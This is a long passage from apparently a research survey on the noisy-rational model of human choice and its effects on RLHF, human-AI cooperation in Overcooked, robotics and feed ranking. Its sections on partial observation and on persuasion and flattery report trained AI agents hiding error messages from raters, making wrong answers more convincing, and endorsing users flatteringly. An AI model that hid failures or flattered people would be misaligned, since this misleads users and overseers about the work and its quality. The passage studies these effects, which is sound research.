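Only the last three are practical, because the first requires the designer to know the reward already. When people followed the model more closely, the inferred reward function wasn't always better. People trained to add up rewards did so reliably, but the reward function inferred from their choices led to worse driving than the one inferred from untrained people. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging moved people significantly towards judging by regret instead.

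All participants had learned the game's scoring system beforehand, so the researchers knew what the reward was. Someone rating advice about a divorce has no scoring system, so a rule for comparing answers might change what they count as good advice, as well as how they report it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which people changed their answers when they thought those answers would train an AI, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

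### Close calls and hidden differences

Suppose 60% of raters prefer one answer to another. The two may be almost equally good, or one may be much better for a reason that few raters notice, such as a flaw in the ninth step of a proof. Xing represents both cases with

log odds = default + β × reward gap

where β now varies from one comparison to the next, according to how much attention the difference gets. The default covers habits such as favouring whichever answer comes first. With no default, a gap of 0.4 at β = 1 gives a 60% preference, and so does a gap of 4 at β = 0.1. A reward model that fixes β at 1 records a gap of 0.4 both times, so a serious but well-hidden flaw looks trivial.

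Collecting more labels can make up for inattentive raters, but it takes many of them. The number needed to find out which answer is better grows with 1/β², so raters who are a tenth as attentive have to supply about a hundred times as many.

Differences in attention can also put answers in the wrong order. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and raters have no default. The table uses one of the attention strengths for which Xing's result holds.

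| Pair | True gap | β | Raters who choose the better answer | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

Most raters correctly prefer A to B and C, and B to C. A gets 60% of the votes against each rival, while B gets 40% against A and 88% against C. If raters see each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their average share of the votes, so it puts B (64%) above A (60%). The best-fitting rewards are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. Raters might vote this way if B and C have the same layout, which makes C's mistake stand out beside B, while A is organised differently and takes more effort to compare.

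The result also depends on which comparisons the developers collect. If raters saw A and B together twice as often as each of the other pairs, the same percentages would produce the right order. The earlier argument that a reward model needs only the right order doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that reliability depends on the reward gap alone.

A more flexible model wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Xing proves that any set of rewards fits the data if the defaults can take any value. Even with the defaults fixed at zero, if β can vary freely, any rewards that agree with the majorities fit, whatever the size of the gaps between those rewards. The learner needs some other evidence about attention.

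Response times may help show how much better one option is than the other. In the experiment with tilted bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the choice carried 0.0001 bits. Even 0.035 bits is very little, and nobody knows whether speed would be as informative when people read long answers. A quick click may mean that the difference was obvious or that the rater didn't read to the end.

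### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Xing then searched Chatbot Arena votes for loops of comparisons whose log odds don't sum to zero, which a single score per language model can't explain. Xing dropped ties (31% of the votes) and kept pairs of models with at least 100 votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

Any set of scores leaves at least 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained. Some of that must be chance, because the loops never balance perfectly in a finite sample. Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model, and the unexplained share averaged 2.5%. Fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2% (p = 0.008), so the votes are inconsistent with the assumption of a single score.

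Raters' votes depart only slightly from the model. The best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 after a rough allowance for noise. Mispredicting an evenly split vote by two or three percentage points would lose about as much. The evidence against the model also weakens to p = 0.06 if ties count as half a win for each side. A single score per chatbot works well for ranking them on a leaderboard.

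The votes also come from many people and many prompts, and pooling them can create loops even if every voter is consistent and attentive. Suppose a third of voters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Xing accepts that the Arena result could arise this way.

Pooling could also hide loops. A reward model scores individual answers, while the Arena test compares whole chatbots, averaged over thousands of prompts. Large inconsistencies for particular answers could cancel out in the average, so the small misfit is only weak evidence about reward models.

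### Cyclic preferences and Nash learning

Some researchers handle cycles with a general preference model, which assigns each answer a position instead of a single score. In the simplest version, the answers are points on a circle, and each one beats those up to half a turn clockwise from it. Three evenly spaced points then form a cycle like the one above.

This makes ordinary rankings harder to represent. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the circle cannot represent a fourth answer that beats all three members of a cycle. Adding dimensions makes this possible, but for any number of dimensions, some cycle is too complicated to represent. Their own model adds an ordinary reward difference to the cyclic part. With one small language model, it improved results on a standard test of reward models by 1.23%. One would expect a gain of that size if most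 preferences fit a single scale.

Without a single score there may be no best answer, so training needs a different goal. Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Rémi Munos and colleagues, treats training as a game in which two language models each try to produce the answer that raters prefer. It looks for the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π's answer preferred to π′'s answer)

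With the three-way cycle, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time, so that no opponent can win more than half of the comparisons. In Xing's example with A, B and C, the solution is always to give A, because A wins a majority of comparisons against both B and C. Nash learning corrects that mistake, but it can't help when a flaw is so well hidden that most raters prefer the worse answer.

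It also does little for minorities. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers a choice between two answers. Without the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, both RLHF and Nash learning always give the first answer if 51% of raters prefer it, and always give the second if that share falls to 49%. The paper also shows that a group can gain far more influence than its size warrants by misreporting its rankings.

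Pairwise votes don't contain enough information to give each group an exactly proportional share. If half of raters rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the raters in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore work out the range of populations that could have produced the votes and choose a policy that gives every group at least some share.

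### When raters see only part of the work

The raters discussed so far could see everything they needed, even if they didn't notice it all. But an AI agent that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of sight. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a rater who sees only a log of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and then chooses by the noisy-rational formula. This rater differs from the standard model only in lacking some of the information.

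In the paper's main example, an agent has to install two pieces of software and can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose installing the second piece successfully is worth 5, failing with a visible error is worth −4, failing with a hidden error is worth −5, and skipping it is worth 0. A rater who sees no message about the second piece can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. If they think the chance of a hidden failure is 10%, the silent log seems to be worth −0.5, much better than the −4 for a visible error.

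If half of all attempts fail, the agent's true average is 0.5 when it shows errors and 0 when it hides them. The averages based on the ratings are 0.5 and 2.25, so training favours hiding errors. With these numbers, the rater would have to think a hidden failure at least 80% likely before silence looked as bad as an error message.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The definition concerns only the rater's overestimate of the result, so it applies whether or not the agent intends to deceive. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to show that it did well. In their example, a suspicious rater assumes that a quiet log means the work wasn't done, so training favours pages of detail that the user doesn't want. They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, a policy that is best by the ratings but isn't actually best must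 show at least one of these faults. The proof covers direct preference optimisation as well as ordinary RLHF.

If the designers know what raters believe when they see each log, they can build those beliefs into the model. In three of four simulated tests, this led to the best policy where standard RLHF hadn't. In the fourth, the ratings didn't contain enough information. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so no rating can show that the user values these two cases differently. When the ratings do contain enough information, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs provably lead to small errors in the inferred values. But real raters don't hold a precise probability for every possible history of a computer, and their beliefs differ.

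### Learning to persuade and flatter

A policy trained on ratings is rewarded as much for an answer that seems right as for one that is right. In a 2024 experiment, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models with RLHF on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people between three and ten minutes to check each answer. Training did not make the answers more correct, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between confidence and high ratings, because the researchers knew which answers were correct and measured the change that training produced.

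Hosking and colleagues found weak evidence of the same thing in 2023. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere at the same level of rated quality. The two models differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

Raters reward flattery even when they have all the facts. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, so the episode doesn't show how much the clicks alone contributed.

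Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, flattering answers left people more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make peace. Participants still rated those answers higher in quality and trusted them more. A reward model fitted to such ratings would favour flattery even if it predicted them perfectly.

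Developers can avoid some of these problems by replacing ratings with written criteria or automatic checks, but they lose information. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million judgements people had made in ordinary life, such as votes on stories and decisions to accept papers. They compared models given only scores on written criteria and automatic checks with models that also learned directly from the texts. The criteria and checks captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but as little as 61% in fields such as fiction and peer review.

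## What does the assumption cost when machines act with people or choose for them?

When a machine acts alongside a person, the result depends on what both of them do. A wrong prediction of the person's next move can therefore reduce the machine's performance immediately, even if its model of the person's goals is exactly right. The size of the reduction depends heavily on whether the person is an opponent or a partner.

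Carroll and colleagues show this with two small games. In both, the machine chooses left or right, and then the person chooses left or right. In the first game, the person tries to minimise the machine's payoff. The machine goes right, where it will get 3 if the person makes the best reply. The person makes a mistake, and the machine gets 7. In the second game, the two share the payoff. The machine goes left because the person can then secure 8, but the person makes a mistake and they get 1, the lowest payoff in the game.

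The first game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. A machine that plans for a perfect opponent in such a game plans for the worst case, so a weaker opponent can only improve its result. Carroll and colleagues think this is why programs trained against other programs could beat human experts at games such as Go. The airport in the earlier security example didn't have this protection, because an attack on terminal A harmed the airport more than it benefited the attacker.

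In a shared game, a machine's best move depends on how reliable its human partner is. Suppose going right in the second game yields 5 whatever the person does. Going left is then better only if the person replies correctly more than 57% of the time. A machine that assumes the person always replies correctly will go left even if the person does so only half the time.

### The first *Overcooked* experiments

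In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested whether this mattered in a longer task, using their version of *Overcooked*. Each soup needs three onions and earns 20 points when a player serves it. The researchers designed five kitchens, most of which make cooperation difficult. In one, the cooks keep getting in each other's way, and in another, neither can serve a soup without the other's help.

For each kitchen, they recorded between 12 and 17 usable games between pairs of people. They split the recordings in half and trained a model of a human player on each half by behaviour cloning. One model became a training partner for a new agent, and the other stood in for a person when they tested that agent. They compared the agent with self-play agents and with agents trained in a small population of similar agents.

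The agents without human data scored very well with agents like themselves and much worse with the stand-in. Some of their failures came from inflexible behaviour. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and would wait there for a soup while its partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents relied on everyone walking round in the same direction and kept bumping into partners who didn't. The agent trained with a clone used both pots and gave way more often, and it scored much higher with the stand-in.

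The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with a clone did better than both other kinds in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. In some cases, it also scored more with a person than two people did together.

This advantage was smaller than it had been with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people, unlike the stand-in, could learn during a game to work around an inflexible partner, for example by keeping out of the corner it always walked through. People's adaptation therefore made up for some of the machine's wrong assumptions, although the people had to do the extra work.

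The result also depends on which games are included. The researchers excluded games in which people seemed to be testing the agent or getting in its way instead of making soup. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Excluding them makes sense for measuring how well the agent cooperates with willing partners, but an agent in real use would also meet unwilling ones.

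### When a human model is worse than none

Carroll and colleagues also tested planners, which calculate their moves instead of learning them by trial and error. One planner treated its partner as near-optimal and revised its plan after every move. Like the self-play agents, it did badly with the stand-in, partly because its plans relied on the partner moving much faster than people do. A planner given an exact model of the stand-in's behaviour did far better.

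A third planner used the other clone as its model of the partner. Although this clone had learned from people playing in the same kitchen, the planner and its partner often got stuck repeating the same few moves until time ran out, and they earned little or nothing. In these tests, assuming a near-optimal partner worked better than relying on a slightly wrong model of a human one.

Part of the problem was that the model treated people's actions as certain when they weren't. To keep the calculations manageable, each clone always took its most probable action, so nothing random could break a loop. Agents that learned by trial and error beside an unaltered clone did well with the stand-in, but even they gained little with real people in the two kitchens where the clone itself played badly.

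These experiments didn't establish why training with a clone helps. It might teach the agent how people behave, or just expose it to more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely but couldn't rule it out. If it were true, varied artificial partners might work just as well, and nobody would have to record people first.

### Partners with other goals

By 2021, researchers were training agents with varied partners, using a method called fictitious co-play. They ran self-play many times, kept early and late versions of each agent, and trained a final agent to work with all of them. The partners differed in habits and skill, but all had trained to maximise the game's score.

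Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, show how this can fail. In one of their kitchens, players can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are further away, so onion soup is the better choice. Every partner in the fictitious co-play pool learned to make only onion soup. When the agent trained with this pool was paired with someone who preferred tomatoes, it put onions in their half-finished tomato soup, which made the soup worthless.

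Someone who always reaches for tomatoes is like the commuter who always took the longer route, and a noisy-rational model based on the game's score would miss the pattern. Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution handles such habits by learning them as the person acts. Yu and colleagues instead give each training partner a hidden reward of its own. They put random weights on events such as picking up a tomato or serving a soup, train a partner to maximise the weighted total, and keep the partners that behave most differently from one another. The final agent trains with these partners and an equal number of ordinary ones, but its only reward is the game's score.

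The new agent scored 278 on average with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, while three earlier methods scored between 16 and 23. Few people would be so single-minded. With clones of recorded players in onion-only kitchens, the new agent did slightly better than the earlier methods in one kitchen and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

Yu and colleagues then divided 60 volunteers among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, and they clearly preferred the new one. When they tried to score as much as possible, the new agent made little difference in the two simplest kitchens, but in the kitchen with the most kinds of order it averaged 383 points, while the others averaged between 317 and 324. The new agent also lost almost no points when people chose the efficient onion soup, so allowing for unusual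 preferences didn't make it much worse with people who lacked them.

The method still needs a designer to list the events that people might care about. Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, there is a hidden reward that can produce it, but the proof doesn't cover someone who changes their behaviour in response to the agent. Carroll and colleagues had found that people do this within a single game.

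### Is human data still needed?

Two studies from 2026 extend this approach, again without training on recorded human play. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) creates deliberately suboptimal partners. It penalises a partner for coming close to a chosen situation, such as standing in a particular passage, so the partner has to find another way to do the job. The partner still plays sensibly, unlike one that sometimes acts at random.

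In one of the harder kitchens, agents trained this way scored 168 with independently trained partners, compared with 107 for the next best method. Without the penalised partners, the score fell to 38. Forty people then played one-minute games with the agents. The new method scored highest in all five kitchens, with the fewest collisions per soup served, and people rated it the smoothest to work with.

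Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary both the partner and the kitchen. Their agent also has to predict the kitchen's state one step later, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner's move. With 73 human participants, it scored higher than five other methods in two kitchens it had not trained in, even though four of the five had trained in them. Participants also found it the most adaptable.

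Zhang and colleagues found signs that their agent had learned to judge a partner's skill. They could tell from the agent's internal activity whether an artificial partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. With human partners, the same method gave estimates that loosely matched how much experience people said they had with the game. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but with a beginner it chose a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

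So in *Overcooked*, at least, a machine no longer needs recordings of people to cooperate with them reasonably well. But when Yu, Kang and Zhang and their colleagues tested their agents with people, none of them included an agent trained with a clone of human players, so we don't know whether adding human data would improve the newer methods further.

Researchers still need to test with people, because the version of an agent that does best with artificial partners may not do best with people. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the agent's behaviour as readable if-then rules. Some rules predict what the partner will do, and others choose the agent's action. For example, if the agent predicts that the person will serve a finished soup, it starts collecting onions for the next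 one. With artificial partners, a version whose action rules ignored the prediction did better in three of the five kitchens. With people, the version that used the prediction had the highest average score in all five, though not every difference was statistically significant.

### Robots and drivers

Partners can also differ from the assumed model in how they judge risk. In the cup-stacking experiment in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Minae Kwon and colleagues offered people a choice of two towers to build with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 0.2 × 105 = 21 points. A noisy-rational model therefore predicts that at least half of people will build the unstable tower, whatever β is.

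Most of the 50 people in an online survey chose the stable one. A second model, which replaced expected reward in the noisy-rational formula with prospect theory's values and decision weights, matched people's choices much more closely.

After ten practice rounds, ten people then built towers with the real arm. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. With the noisy-rational model, the robot tended to reach for a cup that belonged in the unstable tower. This was often the cup the person was reaching for, so the robot had to plan a new movement. With the prospect-theory model, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Both differences were statistically significant, although each person built only one tower with each version after practising.

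The experiment shows that predicting the wrong tower causes practical problems, but it is weaker evidence for prospect theory. The researchers fitted the model to the same kind of choices they used to judge it, and the model had more adjustable numbers than the one it was compared with. With Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 estimates, the unstable tower is worth about 15.7 and the stable one about 14.0, so prospect theory would have made the same wrong prediction as expected utility. A robot that always predicted the tower most people built might have done just as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

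Kwon and colleagues also asked 30 people to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would make them late and cost less. Most people said they would stop, even when the chance of the light turning red was only 5% and carrying on was better on average. When one option was much better than the other, people chose it 93% of the time. The noisy-rational model therefore failed mainly where the options were close in value.

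For a self-driving car waiting to turn left across this driver's path, which mistake it makes matters more than how often it is wrong. If the car wrongly expects the driver to carry on, it loses a few seconds, but if it wrongly expects the driver to stop, they may crash. The people in the survey made the harmless mistake. The researchers tested the dangerous one only with simulated drivers, so the survey doesn't show how often a noisy-rational car would turn into someone's path.

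In tasks like steering, people's errors also come from slow reactions. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) divides the controls of *Lunar Lander* between an agent, which runs the main engine, and its partner, which runs the side thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone. The artificial partners react after about 140 to 190 milliseconds, need a short pause between actions, and don't notice small changes in speed or angle. These limits come from published measurements of human perception and movement, so the researchers didn't need recordings of people playing the game.

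In a pilot study, 20 people played the game alone. On one measure, their play differed by 4.12 from that of the programs with human limits (slow reactions and blurred perception) and by 7.41 from that of programs without them. Two random halves of the group typically differed by 1.19. The programs with human limits matched how long people pressed the side thrusters, but not how much people varied in their use of the main engine. People also tended to favour one side thruster and took about twice as long to correct a tilt, so these limits explain only some of the ways people's play differs from an ideal pilot's.

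Agents trained with the limited programs did about as well with unfamiliar artificial partners as the best alternatives did, but no better. Simmons and colleagues have planned a study in which 100 people will play with each kind of agent. They haven't run it yet, so we don't know whether realistic mistakes in training prepare an agent for people better than varied mistakes do.

### Clicks as considered choices

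Social media services usually choose which posts to show people without asking them what they want. Most services predict what a person will engage with. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. A service that ranks posts this way treats engagement with a post as a sign that the person wants to see it.

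Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model what happens when people's impulses and considered preferences differ. The service in their model aims to make its users better off but measures only their engagement.

Suppose someone opens an app and finds one post worth 6 to them, after allowing for the time it takes to read. Every further post wastes their time and is worth −1. After each post, they have some probability of continuing to the next one on impulse. Otherwise they stop to think, and leave.

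| Probability of scrolling on by impulse | Average posts viewed | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 75% | 4 | 3 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 10 | −3 |

A service that makes its feed harder to leave will increase engagement while making each visit less worthwhile. Once the probability that a person stays for another post passes about 86%, the average visit is worse than none, and a person who realises this will stop opening the app. Engagement then falls from nearly seven posts a visit to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues show that their model can produce both long sessions that bring people little benefit and users who suddenly go "cold turkey".

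More engagement can also be good for people. If the app in the example offered three posts worth 6 each and kept the probability of impulsive scrolling at 50%, the person would again view four posts on average, but the visit would be worth 17 instead of 3. Because the number of posts viewed is the same in both cases, the service can't use it to tell which change it has made. Kleinberg and colleagues work out in general which changes to content raise engagement without making users better off.

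The noisy-rational model would get the example badly wrong. If someone scrolls on three times out of four, the model with β = 1 implies that they value the next wasted post at 1.1 more than leaving, when they would actually be better off by 1 if they left.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured how far the two kinds of preference differ on Twitter. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

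The comparison with the newest tweets matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. The table gives the average difference between Twitter's selection and the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| What users reported about the tweets | Twitter's ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
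| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or the author's | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the service. People preferred the tweets it selected only slightly overall, and they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in date order. If time spent were a good guide to what people wanted, they should have clearly preferred the selected tweets. Both differences are modest, though, and the small overall preference suggests that engagement carries some information about what people want. It seems least reliable for political tweets, where the ranking also increased anger the most.

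Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by how much the person said they wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and it made readers happier. But it achieved this almost entirely by removing tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection.

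People may therefore want one-sided political content on reflection as well as on impulse, so a service that modelled their considered preferences perfectly might still show them a one-sided feed. Milli and colleagues partly remedied this by choosing, among tweets a user liked equally, the ones without political hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The method adds a judgement about what is good for society to users' preferences.

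The re-ranking had few tweets to choose from, and about half of them had already been selected for engagement. A service with thousands of candidates might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than American Twitter users in general. Some people may also say they want the content they think they ought to want.

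Services rarely have such answers, since few users fill in surveys or press a "do not recommend" button. Milli and colleagues describe two ways to make better use of ordinary behaviour. One uses clicks and viewing time only to the extent that they help predict what people say they value. The other is based on when people come back to the service, on the theory that returning the next day is a more considered choice than scrolling to the next post.

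## Can known human errors be written into the model?

Designers who know how people tend to go wrong can add those errors to the model instead of treating them as noise. Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest this can help even when designers know the type of a person's bias but not its strength. Proposals range from measuring β to learning the whole pattern of errors from data. Allowing for more errors requires designers to know or assume more.

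### Measuring β

The smallest change is to keep the noisy-rational formula and measure β instead of setting it to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, do this with a calibration round. They tell a person what the reward is, record what the person does, and pick the β that maximises

Σ [β · value(chosen) − log Σ exp(β · value(option))]

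The outer sum runs over the recorded choices, and the inner sum runs over the options available for each choice. The robot then uses that β to infer rewards it doesn't know.

The researchers tested this on small grids with simulated people, who demonstrated a route, chose between two routes or stopped the robot partway. A fitted β worked almost as well as the true value. It clearly beat the default of 1 when people made many errors, because the default was then too high. The robot lost much less by using the default when it was too low.

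A small example shows why overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that a person values coffee 2 units more than tea or tea 2 units more than coffee. The person prefers coffee but takes tea once by mistake. If the robot assumes β = 0.1, it gives the person's true preference a probability of 45% after seeing this choice. At β = 1 the probability falls to 12%, and at β = 5 to about one in 22,000. If the person correctly takes coffee instead, the robot that assumes β = 0.1 raises the probability of the true preference only slightly, from 50% to 55%. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in general, the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

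They also offer a proof that, if the person never errs, the true reward is a best-fitting one whatever β the robot assumes. But the proof leaves out the formula's denominator. With it included, if someone always takes coffee, the best-fitting reward has the largest gap between coffee and tea that the robot considers possible, which needn't be the true gap. The simulations are better evidence for erring on the low side when choosing β.

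Underestimating β can also cause problems when the robot chooses what to ask. In one simulation, people were very good at comparing routes (β = 10) and very bad at demonstrating them (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both underrated the comparisons and asked worse questions. Even when people were equally reliable at both, the robot learned more from comparisons at low β and more from demonstrations at high β. The common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons is therefore not always best.

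The researchers then gave the simulated people systematic biases. A fitted β improved inference for people who discounted the future too heavily and for people who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but it made little difference for people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best-fitting β for short-sighted people was nearly the same whatever the reward, so a β calibrated on one task also worked on the next. For optimists, it varied with the reward, and the noisy-rational formula could not reproduce the behaviour of the most extreme optimists under any reward function.

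A close fit didn't guarantee a correct inference. When people had a discount factor of 0.1, the formula matched their behaviour well, but about equally well for every candidate reward. A learner that knew the exact bias did better.

The only test with real people had seven participants, who steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls and also compared routes. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations but made no difference to the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Calibration requires a task like this one, where the researchers can choose the reward.

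### Letting β vary

One β per person still can't describe a chess player who becomes careless when short of time. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets β depend on the state:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ β(s) · reward(s))

The sum runs over the states on the path. Since β(s) and reward(s) appear only as a product, we can't tell from one person's behaviour whether they are careless in a certain place or don't care what happens there. Lerner proposes comparing several people who share a goal but differ in skill. That would still not reveal a weakness they all share.

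Setting a low β on narrow bridges, to represent someone who is clumsy there, also makes the formula leave out the danger of a bridge when predicting that person's route. But a clumsy person might well go out of their way to avoid one. Lerner planned experiments with *Overcooked* but didn't run them. The only result is from a toy grid, where a program recovered the settings of simulated agents that followed the formula.

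In RLHF, β can vary from one comparison to the next. Earlier methods set it by the annotator's expertise or the difficulty of the question. Horter and colleagues set it by the answer the annotator chose. They ask a language model to judge how likely it is that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, and calculate

β = logistic(k · (t − D))

where D is the judge's estimate, t is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.02, and a choice with D = 0.1 gets 0.98.

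One example is the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. People read that Linda studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An annotator who chooses the impossible answer gets a low β, but one who answers correctly keeps a high β. A method based only on the question would give less weight to both annotators.

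Suppose three of four annotators give the biased answer. When training starts and both answers have the same score, each label shifts the scores in proportion to its β. With the numbers above, the three biased labels have a combined weight of 0.05, and the unbiased label has a weight of 0.98. With a single β for everyone, the biased labels would outweigh the unbiased one by three to one.

The researchers tested this on about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. They reduced each case to one sound and one biased answer, simulated the annotators' labels, and trained a small language model on the resulting rewards. Before this training, the model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

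| Biased labels for each sound one | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

At three to one, setting β to other fixed values or to random values worked as badly as setting it to 1. A second language model improved from 45.8% to 60.0% with the judge's help. On a smaller set of questions, the method again did far better than a fixed β, but with 21 test questions its advantage over the untrained model wasn't statistically significant.

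The collapse to about 2% is expected if the reward model learns the majority view when the majority is wrong. The improvement depends on how reliably the judge identifies the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β model for the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it identified less than 55% of the time.

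Each pair had one sound and one biased answer, so a judge that identified the biased answer had also identified the wrong one. The baselines were fixed and random values of β, so the comparison doesn't show whether the human labels added anything to the judge's own assessment. Real annotators' mistakes may also be harder to recognise than answers written to display a textbook bias.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide which human preferences count may be paternalistic. They respond that they intervene only where decades of experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is persuasive for the Linda problem, which has a right answer, but less so for a strong dislike of losses, which may be part of what the person values.

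### Errors that repeat

Changing β leaves the errors independent of one another. The Boltzmann policy distribution, from Laidlaw and Dragan, drops that assumption. It supposes that a person makes one noisy choice of a whole policy and then follows it:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β · expected total reward of the policy)

An observer starts with these probabilities and updates them with Bayes' rule as the person acts. For the commuter who keeps walking the longer route A, suppose only two habits are possible. Someone with the route A habit takes A on 95% of days, and someone with the route B habit takes it on 5%. If the route A habit has a starting probability of 5.6%, the forecast chance of route A on day one is 10%, as in the earlier example. The forecast rises to 53% after one walk along A, 91% after two, and 95% after four.

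The same change should help with inferring goals. With the two habits, four walks along A have a probability of 4.5% instead of one in ten thousand, so an observer has much less reason to conclude that the commuter likes something about that route. Laidlaw and Dragan expect better reward inference for similar reasons, but they left testing this to later work.

The distribution covers every possible policy, which is too many for any computer to list. The researchers approximate it with a neural network that takes the current state and a list of random numbers, where each list produces a different policy. They train the network to produce varied policies that earn high reward. They then simulate thousands of games with these policies and train a second network to predict each action from the game so far.

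The predictions were tested on recordings of people playing *Overcooked* in three kitchens. Neither the noisy-rational model nor a model of optimal play did better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, although it was given no human play beforehand and each game lasted less than three minutes. However, it needed the game's scoring rule, and it may not do well with people who play very badly, because it gives habits that greatly lower the score a very low starting probability.

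Agents trained with partners drawn from this distribution also cooked better than those trained with noisy-rational partners, and nearly as well as those trained with a clone. The test partner was a clone, not a person. Surprisingly, agents that could remember their partner's earlier moves did little better than those that couldn't. The researchers suspect agents with memory are harder to train. It is also possible that the benefit came from practising with varied partners, as in the later *Overcooked* studies, rather than from working out each partner's habits.

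### Limits on planning

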